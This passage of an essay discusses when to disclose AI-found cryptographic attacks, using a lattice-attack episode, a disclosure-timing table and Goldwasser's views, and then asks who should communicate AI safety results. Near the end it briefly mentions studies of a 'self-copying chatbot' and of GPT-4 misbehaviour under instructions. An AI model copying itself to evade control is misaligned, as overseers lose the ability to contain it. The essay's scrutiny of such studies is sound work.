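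Publishing immediately can also cause harm. In April 2024 the researcher Yilei Chen posted a quantum attack on lattices that looked much more serious than Anthropic's. Within eight days, two readers independently found an error that Chen could not fix. Open publication exposed the mistake quickly, but cryptographers had spent a week wondering whether the new standards would have to be abandoned. In a confidential review, the same experts might have found the error without the scare.

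The timing of a public warning matters more if attackers could use the discovery. Suppose replacing a weak kind of encryption worldwide would take two years. Attackers have a 20% chance each year of finding the weakness themselves, and a public warning that it exists raises that chance to 40%.

| Approach | Chance that attackers find the weakness before the work is done |
|---|---|
| Warn everyone now | 64% |
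| Do nothing for a year, then warn everyone | 71% |
| Tell the main suppliers privately, let them do half the work in a year, then warn everyone | 52% |

Staying silent helps here only if somebody uses the time to fix the problem. If the private warning leaks immediately, the third approach is no better than the first. All three approaches assume that nobody publishes the method, since publishing it would show attackers how to exploit the weakness.

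The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser welcomes coordination between AI companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers, and calls responsible disclosure essential when people need time to protect deployed systems (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). But she distinguishes caution about disclosing discoveries from slowing the research itself. She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of companies, and that cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it.

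Goldwasser's article states that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in continued research. Her argument is still strong for countries with capable rivals. It is weaker if the leading AI companies are far ahead of everyone else, because a pause would delay the discovery of weaknesses that attackers could not yet find. Outsiders can't easily judge how large that lead is in cryptography.

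The two sets of findings from late 2026 suggest that it is reasonable to publish an attack in full when nobody can use it, and to withhold the method when it could harm people. Anthropic could safely publish the lattice attack, which let other researchers check it. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods for attacking encryption in current use, which protects people but leaves everyone outside a small group unable to check their claims.

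Safety researchers face a milder version of this choice. Summerfield and colleagues accept that running every possible control could delay a study until its models are out of date, and that early release is sometimes right, but they think the field favours speed too much. Apollo, for instance, labelled one early note as less rigorous than its usual papers, but others can still cite the result as if it were firm.

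### Who should speak

AI companies usually know about a result first and have the full record of how they got it. They should therefore publish the instructions they gave the model along with its behaviour. Doing so would have prevented much of the confusion over GPT-4. But they are poorly placed to judge how important their own results are, because both alarm and reassurance can affect what investors pay for their shares. This has applied even more to Anthropic since it became a public company in November 2026.

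An independent panel can make that judgement more credibly, but it depends on the company for access. CIRG could assess the attack that Anthropic showed its members, but experts cannot check whether a company has told them about everything it found. CIRG therefore could not confirm that Anthropic had found no better attack for ordinary computers, and it attributed that statement to the company.

Governments can act on secret information and order their own agencies to replace vulnerable systems, but secrecy also makes them bad at explaining why. On December 2, for example, American agencies addressed two audiences in two notices that seemed to conflict. A single notice with separate advice for each group would have been clearer without disclosing anything more.

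Journalists reach the most people and can compare what everyone else says. Few can check a mathematical proof, especially on the day it comes out. But they can ask what the researchers told the AI to do, how often it did so, what happened in a comparison group and who outside the company has seen the evidence. For the story of the self-copying chatbot, Quanta Magazine found some of the most important answers in the transcripts.
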